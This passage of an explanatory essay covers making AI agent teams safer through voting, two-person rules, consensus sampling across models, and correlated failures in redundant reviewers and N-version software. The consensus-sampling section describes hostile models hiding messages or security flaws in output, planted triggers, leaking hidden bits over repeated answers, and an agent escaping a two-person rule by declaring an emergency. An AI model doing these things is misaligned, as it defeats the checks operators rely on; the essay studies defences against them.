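Another remedy, which needs no communication, is for each agent to ask what its estimate implies if it is the highest of all, since only then does the agent's decision change the outcome. Suppose the true values of possible actions and the agents' errors each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two agents should then act only if their estimates exceed 0.54, and four agents only if theirs exceed 1. A forum post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that the curse isn't a flaw of agents as such, because agents that understand their own fallibility will act more cautiously. The calculation requires a good guess at the number of agents and the size of their errors, which people rarely have, though developers of an agent team at least know how many agents they have started.

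Finally, agents can keep their own opinions but defer on the decision by following an existing law or institution, letting one agreed member decide, or holding a vote. In a simulation with five agents, a majority vote did nearly as well as agents that knew the true value. For the ten agents above, requiring six votes would cut the chance of the harmful act from 40% to about three in a million, if their errors were independent. People can break such an agreement, but an operator can enforce it on software agents by withholding the credentials to act until a simple program has counted the votes.

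One objection is that this kind of deference would also have stopped people whose disobedience did good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that a vote including outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. They also accept that unilateral action may have been good on balance in the past because people deferred too much to authority, a bias the curse would have partly corrected. A sceptical reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that the phenomenon is mostly beneficial and objects that people cite it mainly to stop others from acting.

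Agent teams can avoid much of this conflict by using different rules for warnings and actions. Suppose a danger is hard to see, and each of ten agents has an independent 30% chance of noticing it. If any one of them can raise the alarm, it will sound 97% of the time, provided that agents report what they see, which members of groups often fail to do. If six must agree first, it will sound less than 5% of the time. Letting one agent call a person or pause a reversible job does little harm when the agent is mistaken, while letting one agent reconfigure the grid could do a great deal. Separate rules don't help when the warning itself does the damage, as with the scientists and the pathogen, or when no person can respond in time.

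### Two people for one dangerous act

The handling of nuclear weapons is a practical example of a unanimity rule. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present for any operation with a US nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise. The U.S. Air Force designates "no-lone zones" where nobody may work alone. In missile silos, the hardware also enforces the rule. A launch requires turning two keys that are too far apart for one person to turn both in time, according to *Two-man rule*, an entry on the nuclear command website The President and the Bomb.

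Both people must understand the safety and security requirements and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step in the task. A second AI agent that only confirms that the first one filled in the form would fail this test. To count as the second person on the grid, it would need its own access to the relay settings and enough skill to notice an incorrect setting.

The manual limits the number of people taking part to the minimum that the operation needs, so it doesn't treat more people as automatically safer. To deal with the lack of a safe state, it permits deviations from the rules in an emergency, but even then nobody may use a weapon without a valid, authenticated order. The Air Force's version, quoted in The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, adds that war plan exercises don't count as emergencies. Without limits like these, a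 person or an AI agent could escape the rule by declaring an emergency.

### Consensus sampling

The two-person rule protects against sabotage as well as mistakes, as long as the second person is honest and can recognise a wrong step. In AI output, a wrong step may be impossible to recognise. A model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking picture, or a security flaw in a long program, in ways that no inspection can reliably detect. Voting is also hard to apply, because two models asked for the same program will almost never write identical code. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, instead propose a method that compares how likely each model was to produce an output.

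A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so multiplying these along a text gives the probability that the model would write the whole text. The method takes $k$ models, a number $s$ of them that the user assumes to be safe, and a maximum number of rounds $R$. Nobody needs to know which models are the safe ones. Each round works as follows:

1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and have it produce an output $y$.
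2. Compute the probability that each of the $k$ models would have produced $y$, and sort these from smallest to largest.
3. Accept $y$ with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ smallest values divided by the average of all $k$.

If the system accepts no output in any round, it abstains and returns nothing. Suppose there are three models and $s = 2$. An output always passes if all three models give it the same probability. If one model gives an output a probability of 30% and the other two give it one in a million, it passes about once in 100,000 times.

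The guarantee follows from the third step. In any one round, the chance of drawing $y$ and accepting it comes out as exactly the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities. This can't exceed the average over the safe models, so hostile models can make an output rarer but can't make it more common than the safe models would. Over $R$ rounds the risk grows at most $R$-fold. For any set $U$ of unsafe outputs,

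$$P(\text{output in } U) \le R \cdot \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(U)$$

where $p_{(1)}(U), \ldots, p_{(s)}(U)$ are the risks of the $s$ safest models. If these produce something unsafe once in a million times on average, ten rounds give a risk of at most one in 100,000. The bound holds for every prompt, and nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance.

Consensus sampling protects against a hostile reviewer differently from a vote. Suppose two of the three grid reviewers are honest and each wrongly approves 10% of dangerous changes, with independent errors, while the third approves everything. One round of consensus sampling would approve 10% of dangerous changes, reject 45% and abstain on the rest. A majority vote would approve 19%, and a unanimous vote would approve 1%. Consensus sampling keeps the hostile reviewer from raising the risk above that of a single honest reviewer, but it doesn't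 use the honest reviewers' independence to lower it. It is most useful for long outputs, where nobody can count matching votes.

How often the system abstains depends on the overlap between the safe models, meaning how far they spread their probability over the same outputs. For each output, take the smallest probability that any safe model gives it, and add these up over all outputs. The resulting overlap $\Delta$ is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never produce the same thing. If a majority of the models are safe ($s > k/2$), then

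$$P(\text{abstain}) \le \left(1 - \frac{\Delta}{s}\right)^R$$

With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining after $R$ rounds is at most $0.9^R$. Ten rounds keep it below 35%. Getting it below 1% takes 44 rounds, which raises the risk bound to 44 times the safe models' average risk. If the safe models don't overlap, the system may always abstain. The risk bound doesn't require a safe majority and still holds with $s = 1$, but a single hostile model can then block every answer.

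Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on the image generator Janus-Pro-7B. For each of 30 prompts, two sources produced ordinary images and a third hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. Choosing a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. But the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the experiment did not test the method with models from different companies. Earlier work found very little overlap even between harmless language models, and in long texts the overlap may shrink exponentially with length. The method is more promising for short answers and tightly specified outputs, such as chemical formulas.

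The assumption that at least $s$ models are safe is hard to verify, and Kalai and colleagues call it "neither trivial nor inherently justified". The method will probably help if someone has planted a secret trigger in one model, because the others are unlikely to respond to it, but it fails if a prompt defeats the safety training of every model. Repeated use also weakens the protection, since each answer can leak up to $\log_2(R+1)$ bits of a hidden message, and an attacker can collect these over many answers.

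Abstaining is a problem for a system that has to act. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), describes a variant that keeps the rejected candidates. If every round fails, it has a 50% chance of abstaining and otherwise returns one of the candidates that came closest to passing. This halves the number of abstentions, but the models did not agree on the extra answers well enough for them to pass. An operator reviewing routine settings has little reason to accept these answers, because waiting for a person only causes a delay.

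## Why shared causes limit what redundancy can do

Most of the panel error rates given so far assume independent errors, but copies of one AI model share their training, usually read the same documents, and may use the same simulation.

### One cause or a chain of failures

Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian university NTNU, that nearly five decades of analysis have produced no generally accepted definition of a common-cause failure. The definition they consider perhaps the most comprehensive, from 1980, requires a single underlying defect or physical phenomenon to disable several items within a critical period, such as the length of a flight. It excludes cascades, in which one part's failure causes the next, as when a power line trips and the electricity it carried overloads a neighbouring line.

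If a faulty simulation shows a dangerous change as safe and all three grid reviewers believe it, their failure has a common cause. If one reviewer misreads a correct simulation and the other two rely on its summary, the failure is a cascade. Both cases end with three wrong votes, but they need different remedies. Preventing the reviewers from seeing one another's summaries would stop the cascade but would not correct the faulty simulation.

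Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause into a root cause, what goes wrong, and a coupling factor, what exposes several parts to it. For example, if two pressure sensors share a tap and solids plug it, the solids are the root cause and the shared tap is the coupling factor. Keeping solids out would help even a plant with one sensor, whereas giving each sensor its own tap only makes the second sensor a better backup. The coupling factors Rausand and Lundteigen list include the same design, software, staff, procedures and location. Copies of an AI model share at least their design and software, and usually their instructions.

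### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, summarises all shared causes in one number. It splits a component's failure rate $\lambda$ into a part that affects that component alone and a part that disables every component in the group:

$$\lambda = (1-\beta)\lambda + \beta\lambda$$

The beta factor, $\beta$, is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. Nuclear engineers developed much of the study of common-cause failures, and Rausand and Lundteigen describe the beta factor as perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries.

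Consider a safety sensor whose faults stay hidden until the next test, with a time $\tau$ between tests. At time $t$ after a test, the sensor is dead with probability of about $\lambda t$, which averages $\lambda\tau/2$ over the interval. Two independent sensors are both dead with probability $(\lambda t)^2$, which averages $(\lambda\tau)^2/3$. If either sensor can shut the plant down, the pair's average probability of failing when needed is

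$$P \approx \frac{[(1-\beta)\lambda\tau]^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\lambda\tau}{2}$$

Suppose $\lambda\tau$ is 2%. One sensor then misses 1% of emergencies, and two independent sensors would miss about 0.013%, a 75-fold improvement. If $\beta$ is 10%, the pair misses 0.11%, only a ninefold improvement, and common causes account for nine tenths of those misses. Extra sensors could never raise the improvement above tenfold, because they reduce the first term but not the second.

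Estimates of $\beta$ vary widely. A 37-question checklist in the international safety standard IEC 61508 gives values between 0.5% and 5% for a safety system's logic units and between 1% and 10% for its sensors and final elements, such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem arbitrary. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites older data with values from 7% to 40%. With dependence of that size, components must be much more reliable. A two-out-of-three system could keep its failure probability below one in 1,000 with independent components that each fail 1.8% of the time, but with common causes included, they would realistically have to fail less than 0.5% of the time.

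Littlewood also doubts that $\beta$ stays constant as components improve. Better engineering might remove the faults specific to each component and leave the shared ones, so a growing proportion of the remaining failures would have a common cause. There was little hard evidence for or against this.

Another weakness of the beta-factor model is that it assumes every common cause disables the whole group. Rausand and Lundteigen give the example of a shock that disables each of three components with probability 20%, independently of the others. All three fail in 0.8% of shocks, but at least two fail in 10.4%. A system that needs two working components is therefore 13 times as likely to fail in a shock as one that needs only one. The alpha-factor model allows for such partial failures, and O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, describe it as one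 of the most widely adopted models. *Handbook Vol. 1* from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, still covers both.

### Correlated reviewers

For AI reviewers it is often easier to measure how far their errors coincide than to trace each error to a cause. Let $X_1$ be 1 when the first reviewer is wrong about a case and 0 when it is right, and define $X_2$ in the same way for the second. If both have error rate $p$, each variable has variance $p(1-p)$, and their correlation is

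$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{both wrong}) - p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

Rearranging gives

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

The first term is the result for independent errors, and the second is the amount that shared errors add. At $p$ = 10% and $\rho$ = 0.4, 4.6% of dangerous changes get past both grid reviewers, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. If the first reviewer misses a change, the second has a 46% chance of missing it too.

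With three or more reviewers, $\rho$ no longer settles the answer, because it describes only pairs. A simple way to fill the gap is a mixture model. With probability $\rho$, all the reviewers share one draw, so they are all right or all wrong together. Otherwise they err independently. Any two of them are then both wrong with probability $\rho p + (1-\rho)p^2$, which equals the formula above. The majority of three is wrong with probability

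$$P(\text{majority wrong}) = \rho p + (1-\rho)(3p^2 - 2p^3)$$

For the grid panel this is 4% + 0.6 × 2.8%, or 5.7%.

| Reviewers | Majority wrong if errors are independent | Majority wrong if ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 4.02% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 4% |

Adding reviewers cannot bring the error rate below 4%, the share of cases in which the shared draw is wrong. Here $\rho$ plays almost the same role as $\beta$, since it is the fraction of each reviewer's errors that come from the shared draw. Letting any one reviewer block a change doesn't help much either, because all three still miss the same 4.1% of dangerous changes, about 40 times the rate for independent reviewers.

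Once there are a few reviewers, an operator would do better to reduce the correlation $\rho$ between them than to add more. Lowering $\rho$ from 0.4 to 0.2 cuts the error rate of three reviewers to 4.2%, about the same as that of seven reviewers at 0.4.

### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes expresses the same loss as a head count. Suppose there are $n$ reviewers with equal error rates and the same correlation $\rho$ between every pair. The average of their errors, $\bar{X}$, has $n$ variance terms and $n(n-1)$ covariance terms, so

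$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]$$

An average of $m$ independent votes would have variance $p(1-p)/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Three reviewers with a correlation of $\rho = 0.4$ carry as much information as 1.67 independent ones. Ten are equivalent to 2.2, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to $1/\rho$, or 2.5.

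The formula assumes that every reviewer is equally good, every pair is equally correlated, and every vote has the same weight. A panel of two near-identical models and one very different model breaks the second assumption. The formula also measures the variability of an average, not the error rate of a majority. In the mixture model, an unlimited panel counts as 2.5 votes yet errs 4% of the time, whereas three independent reviewers err 2.8% of the time. The effective number shows how little a big panel may add, but an operator can't rely on the jury formula to turn it into the right error rate.

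### Why independent work still fails together

Reviewers can make correlated errors even if they don't copy each other. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a study for NASA on safety-critical programs. An aircraft maker might have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions, and take a majority vote on the output, hoping that the teams would make unrelated mistakes.

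Eckhardt and Lee treat each version as a random pick from all the programs that programmers might write for the job. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of those programs that fail on input $x$. Later authors call this the difficulty of the input. For any one input, two randomly picked versions fail independently, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Nobody knows which input will come next, though, so the system's failure rate is the average over all inputs:

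$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the naive answer. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is zero only if every input that can occur is equally hard. Their example uses two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26% of the time, not the 25% expected if they were independent. One coin landing tails suggests that the second condition holds, just as one program failing suggests that the input was hard.

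The effect is larger when difficulty varies more. Suppose four fifths of dangerous grid changes are plain and each reviewer misses 0.5% of them. The rest are subtle, and each reviewer misses 48% of those. Overall, a reviewer still misses 10%. Two reviewers both miss

$$0.8 \times 0.005^2 + 0.2 \times 0.48^2 \approx 4.6\%$$

The joint failure rate is the same as before, so $\rho$ is again 0.4. But a majority of three now errs 9.4% of the time, compared with 5.7% in the mixture model. This is hardly better than a single reviewer, because each vote on a subtle change is close to a coin toss and combining three such votes helps very little. Two panels can therefore have the same error rates for individual reviewers and the same correlation, yet differ greatly in how much voting helps.

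Whether a larger panel helps depends largely on whether each reviewer's error rate on the subtle changes is below 50%. At 48%, a large enough panel would eventually get the subtle changes right, though a panel of 101 would still err on about 7% of all dangerous changes. At 52%, one reviewer would err on 10.8% of all dangerous changes, three would err on 10.6%, and a panel of 101 would err on about 13%. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in their calculations, where adding versions at first reduced failures and later increased them. If voters err independently, an average error rate below one half is enough for them to benefit from a majority vote, but it does not guarantee a benefit when reviewers find the same changes hard.

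Even mild variation in difficulty can greatly increase the number of versions needed to meet a strict reliability target. In one hypothetical case, about 99% of inputs cause no failures in any program, and the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of programs to fail. The average version fails two times in 10,000. Getting the system below one failure in a billion would take 17 versions, whereas five would be enough if versions failed independently. The difficulty distribution in this case was invented because nobody had the data to estimate a real one.

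Hardware behaves similarly. Littlewood describes a model by Hughes in which two identical pumps serve an emergency cooling system. If one pump fails to start, the conditions are probably stressful for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. A finished program, by contrast, normally gives the same result each time it receives the same input, so the uncertainty is about which program the team happened to write.

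Copies of a language model are more like the pumps, because their answers to the same case can vary. The theory then applies with $\theta(x)$ as the chance that a fresh attempt at case $x$ goes wrong. A developer can estimate $\theta(x)$ by running the model on the same test case a hundred times, whereas estimating it for conventional software would require commissioning many programs, which is rarely affordable. Repeated runs give this estimate only for cases whose correct answer is known, and they won't reveal hard cases missing from the test.

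### Different methods on purpose

A group can try to avoid shared difficulty by working in deliberately different ways. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that follow different methods, for example with different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method has its own difficulty for each input. If one version comes from method A and the other from method B, then

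$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If B tends to do well where A does badly, the pair fails together less often than independent versions would.

Suppose half of all dangerous changes to the grid involve current limits and half involve timing. Model A misses 2% of the current-limit problems and 18% of the timing problems, while model B does the reverse. Each misses 10% overall. If two reviewers both run A, 1.64% of dangerous changes get past both of them. If one runs A and the other runs B, only 0.36% do (0.02 × 0.18), well under the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

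Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the field in *Modelling software design diversity* and saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Their one example of it came from a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors, and data from separately written programs gave a positive value. Even with a positive covariance, the theory still favours diversity in systems that need only one working version. If the methods are equally reliable, mixing them is expected to beat using one throughout. Splitting five versions among three methods as two, two and one also beats three, one and one.

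Pairing A with a model that has opposite strengths can be worse than using two copies of A if that model is much less reliable overall. For example, a third model that missed 60% of the current problems and 12% of the timing problems would have strengths opposite to A's, but pairing it with A would leave 1.68% of dangerous changes undetected, slightly more than two copies of A would.

Diversity can also make a majority vote worse, as Littlewood and colleagues point out. Suppose three kinds of trap each make up 5% of dangerous changes. Model A always misses the first and second kinds, B the second and third, and C the first and third, and they make no other mistakes. Each model misses 10% of dangerous changes, and so would a majority of three copies of A. A majority of A, B and C misses 15%, because two of the three models miss each kind of trap. If any one model could block a change, the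 mixed panel would miss nothing. An operator who uses different models should therefore choose a voting rule that suits those models' weaknesses.

### When shared errors help

Correlation helps when every part has to succeed, because errors that bunch together on a few cases leave more cases with no errors. Under the unanimity rule for the grid, independent errors block 27.1% of safe changes, but with $\rho$ = 0.4 in the mixture model the figure falls to 20.3% (0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 27.1%). A plan with twenty steps that each go right 99% of the time succeeds 82% of the time if the errors are independent and 89% of the time at the same correlation.

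The operator can't have this benefit without the harm. Out of 1,000 proposals, 100 of them dangerous, the correlation prevents about 62 wrongful rejections of safe changes but lets through about four more dangerous ones. Under the unanimity rule, the correlation therefore leaves the operator worse off if one wrongful approval does more harm than about 16 wrongful rejections.

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, turned this contrast into a general theorem and tested it on AI. Their smallest example has two beliefs that are each wrong 20% of the time. If the system fails only when both are wrong, independent errors cause failure 4% of the time and fully shared errors 20%. If it fails when either is wrong, the figures are 36% and 20%. Errors that tend to occur together do less harm than independent ones when a second mistake adds little to the damage of the first,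 but more harm when it compounds that damage, for example by removing the backup.

One of their tests used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and depend on hints from teammates. Each of four players secretly followed one of two conventions for interpreting hints, and the others had to work out which. A single teammate who identified a player's convention could usually save that player's most important cards, so each player's three teammates formed a redundant group. Five language models read the opening rounds of 250 games and guessed every player's convention.

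When the only evidence of a player's convention was a hint the player had received, GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time. If the errors of three copies had been independent, all three would have been wrong 3.4% of the time for the first model and 0.15% for the second. The actual rates were 16% and 9%. Beaumaster and Schrater measure redundancy as the number of independent observers who would all be wrong as often as the three copies were. (This differs from $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, which concerns the average vote.) Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini were equivalent to 1.64 independent observers, and three of Opus 5.5 to 1.11. The more accurate model made far fewer occasional errors, but all its copies shared most of the errors that remained, much as Littlewood had feared for $\beta$.

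Eckhardt and Lee's explanation accounts for most of this. A statistical model predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate using only how accurate each AI model was and how hard each player was to read. A much more trivial shared cause was the order in which the prompt listed the conventions. When a player had received no hint, most answers named the first one. Having Opus 5.5 use 13 times as many tokens on each answer reduced this tendency, but for players who had received a hint, three copies were still worth only 1.10 observers.

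Shared errors also made the teams play worse. Beaumaster and Schrater planted wrong beliefs in the players at controlled rates. In games where the team could survive at least one serious mistake, giving every observer the same wrong belief removed 17 to 35 percentage points of the possible gain from using the beliefs. When the team could survive four serious mistakes and beliefs were between 62% and 73% accurate, acting on them helped if the errors were independent and did harm if they were shared, even though an accuracy score would be the same in both cases.

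When a single serious mistake could end the game, Hanabi also required every belief to be right. Beaumaster and Schrater had predicted that shared errors would then help on balance, but the loss of backup cancelled the gain, and the net effect was close to zero. The two effects were clearer in data on human judgement. Among the most accurate third of participants in a forecasting tournament, three forecasters were all right on 64.5% of questions, compared with the 55.5% expected if their errors were independent. Among the most accurate tenth, three were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, about 20 times the expected 0.15%.

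## Experiments with separately written programs

In N-version programming, which Eckhardt and Lee analysed, several teams separately write versions of the same program from one specification, the document that sets out what the program must do. A majority vote among the N versions decides the output.

By the mid-1980s, a few safety-critical systems already used two separately written programs. One pair controlled the wing slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and another controlled railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden. A majority vote cannot settle a disagreement between two programs, so a disagreement triggered a safe response. The Airbus system disconnected itself and left the crew to use backup procedures, and the railway signals turned red.

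Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the method's leading advocate, suggested that versions that had not gone through the usual testing could be combined into a highly reliable system at lower cost. Another proposal was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. Both ideas depended on the versions failing independently, which Eckhardt and Lee's theory gave good reason to doubt.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

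Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from a specification for part of a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another.

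Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs. Each finished program then had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson drew a different 200 for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from every version and so hidden what they wanted to measure. They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A version failed on an input if it crashed or got any of its 241 results wrong (the launch decision and 240 intermediate results). Since each input represented an unusual radar event, they estimated that the million inputs corresponded to about twenty years of use.

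Of the 27 programs, 23 got more than 99.9% of the inputs right, including six that never failed. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, or about 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on about 127, according to a recalculation in the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?*. At least three programs failed together on 704 inputs, compared with fewer than one expected under independence, and eight failed together on two inputs.

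All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher or textbook at one of them can't explain these faults. Experience didn't prevent them either, since the most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in other programs.

### The same mistake and the same failure

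One shared fault was in the check for whether three radar points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. If the points are in line, the angle is 180 degrees when the chosen point lies between the others and zero when it lies at one end, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these values. As a result, one program failed on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first failed whenever the second did.

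Programs with the same mistake didn't always fail on the same inputs, though. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not at the limited precision the task required. The mistake made each program fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more fail on the same input only eight times.

Separate teams can make unrelated mistakes in different parts of their programs and still fail on the same inputs. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures back to the code and found that some special cases cause trouble in several different parts of the solution.

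Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes another way for this to happen. Suppose a condition holds if any group of radar points meets it. A program that misjudges one group still gives the right answer whenever another group meets the condition, so the mistake affects the output only when no other group does. Two programs with unrelated mistakes will then fail on the same inputs. In the simplest case, each program makes an internal error with probability $e$, independently of the other, and a share $P_0$ of inputs let such errors through to the output. Each program fails at a rate of $eP_0$, and both fail together at a rate of $e^2P_0$. Compared with the independent prediction, joint failures are more common by a factor of

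$$\frac{e^2P_0}{(eP_0)^2} = \frac{1}{P_0}$$

If one input in 20 lets errors through, joint failures are 20 times as common as independence predicts. The interceptor program contains many such conditions, and Bishop thinks it may be close to a worst case. This is a fair reason not to apply the exact figures to other software. However, correlated failures also limited the gains from voting in later experiments where this effect could only have been small.

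### The dispute

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment for years. They argued that students had written the programs casually, with no required development method, and that 200 test cases were far too few for software on which lives depend. The specification was only six pages, and one student's program was just 327 lines of code, which left little room for versions to differ. They believed a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the million-input test.

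In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson saw no basis for calling the programs poor, because the average program had failed on only 0.07% of inputs. The students had tested their own work, and the 200 cases only decided which programs could enter the experiment. The study UCLA preferred, in which six teams wrote flight-control software, also used students and small programs. Its specification was 64 pages long largely because it prescribed the algorithms, which Knight and Leveson thought left less room for diversity. The study also counted identical faults and reported no test of whether failures coincided. Counting faults can give a very different picture from counting joint failures, as the cosine mistake shows.

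Joseph's more technical objection was that if two programs fail on the same input but give different wrong answers, a voter can detect that there is no majority, so the system doesn't act on a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails if it gives no answer when it needs one. Which of them is right depends on whether the system can safely stop. A railway signal can turn red, but an aircraft in flight still needs its controls. The distinction made no difference in this experiment, because separate votes on each of the 241 results gave the same outcome.

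A larger NASA study, led by David Eckhardt, soon supported Knight and Leveson. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports that sixty programmers from four universities wrote twenty versions of an aerospace program. According to Knight and Leveson, the development method closely resembled UCLA's, Kelly was one of the researchers, and the results again contradicted the assumption that separately written versions fail independently.

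The critics were probably right that better development reduces shared faults. Bishop reports that a later flight-control experiment, with a stricter process and much more testing, ended with 11 of 12 versions apparently free of faults. Its programs had about 0.05 faults per 1,000 lines of code, compared with around three in Knight and Leveson's. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the process and how much from the testing, but a single program developed with the same care would have benefited too.

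### Voting helped anyway

Knight and Leveson concluded that the programs did not fail independently, but they explicitly did not conclude that voting is useless. In their data, voting greatly reduced failures on average. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that a single program failed on about 698 inputs per million on average and a majority vote among three on about 37, a 19-fold reduction. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average group of three would have failed on about one input per million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining failures more than thirtyfold.

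One bad program accounts for much of the average improvement, which falls from 19-fold to 11-fold without it. Littlewood and colleagues also warn that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Voting gives good protection to a buyer who can't tell which program is bad, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular group will be more reliable than a particular program.

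Three programs also cost more than one, and the developer could spend the extra money on improving a single version. The software researcher Les Hatton argued in 1997 that three ordinary versions would usually be a better use of the money, and that their advantage would grow as programs became more reliable. The data that Littlewood and colleagues examined are mixed. When they removed Knight and Leveson's worst programs one by one, the benefit of voting first shrank and later grew to at least 25-fold. In the NASA experiment, the benefit was only about twofold under the conditions in which single programs were most reliable. Predicting which pattern a new project will follow is very difficult and may be impossible.

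### The experiment with coding agents

AI coding agents make it much cheaper to produce extra versions. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment from the original specification. It used 23 models in five coding tools: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, for a total of 69 attempts.

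Of these, 48 passed a 200-case acceptance test. Twelve of the other 21 had not produced the required program, five crashed immediately, and four gave wrong answers. The 48 then ran on a million random inputs, with the same strict definition of failure as in 1986. Twenty-seven never failed, most of the others failed a few hundred times, and one failed 10,469 times.

| Language | Programs that passed the acceptance test | Expected joint failures if independent | Observed joint failures |
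|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 18 of 23 | 24.0 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 of 23 | 4.9 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 of 23 | 2.7 | 419 |
| All | 48 of 69 | 115.4 | 429 |

Joint failures were 17 times as common as expected by chance among the Python programs and 155 times as common among the Pascal ones. The ratio for all 48 programs is only 3.7, but about 85 of the 115 joint failures expected by chance involve the single program that failed 10,469 times. The lower ratio therefore doesn't mean that mixing languages made failures more independent.

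Since there were only 429 joint failures in total, the 419 in each language must be largely the same inputs. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, there were 121 in which the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. This happened even when the programs came from different coding tools, in 87 of 158 such pairs.

The main cause was another mistake in geometry, which affected two of the conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles can differ greatly in size when the points are almost in a line. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 8, a program with this fault wrongly determines that the points don't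 fit.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This explanation is convincing for a less common fault involving angles near 180 degrees, where two reasonable methods disagree at limited precision. It is less convincing for the circle errors, since whether points fit inside a circle seems clear enough. The agents apparently took the same tempting shortcut, much as several students had overlooked the same case.

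Ron and colleagues then tested all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. A group failed on an input if at least two of its programs did. The average group failed on 131 inputs, compared with 387 for the average single program. 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on about 0.3 inputs per million.

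As in 1986, much of the average improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all single-program failures. Voting gave no protection against the common mistake when two members of a group shared it. The totals are almost exactly what would result if 18 of the 48 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs. About 31% of groups would then contain at least two of those programs and fail on all 419. No group failed on more than 419 inputs, so voting did at least limit the number of failures in the worst case.

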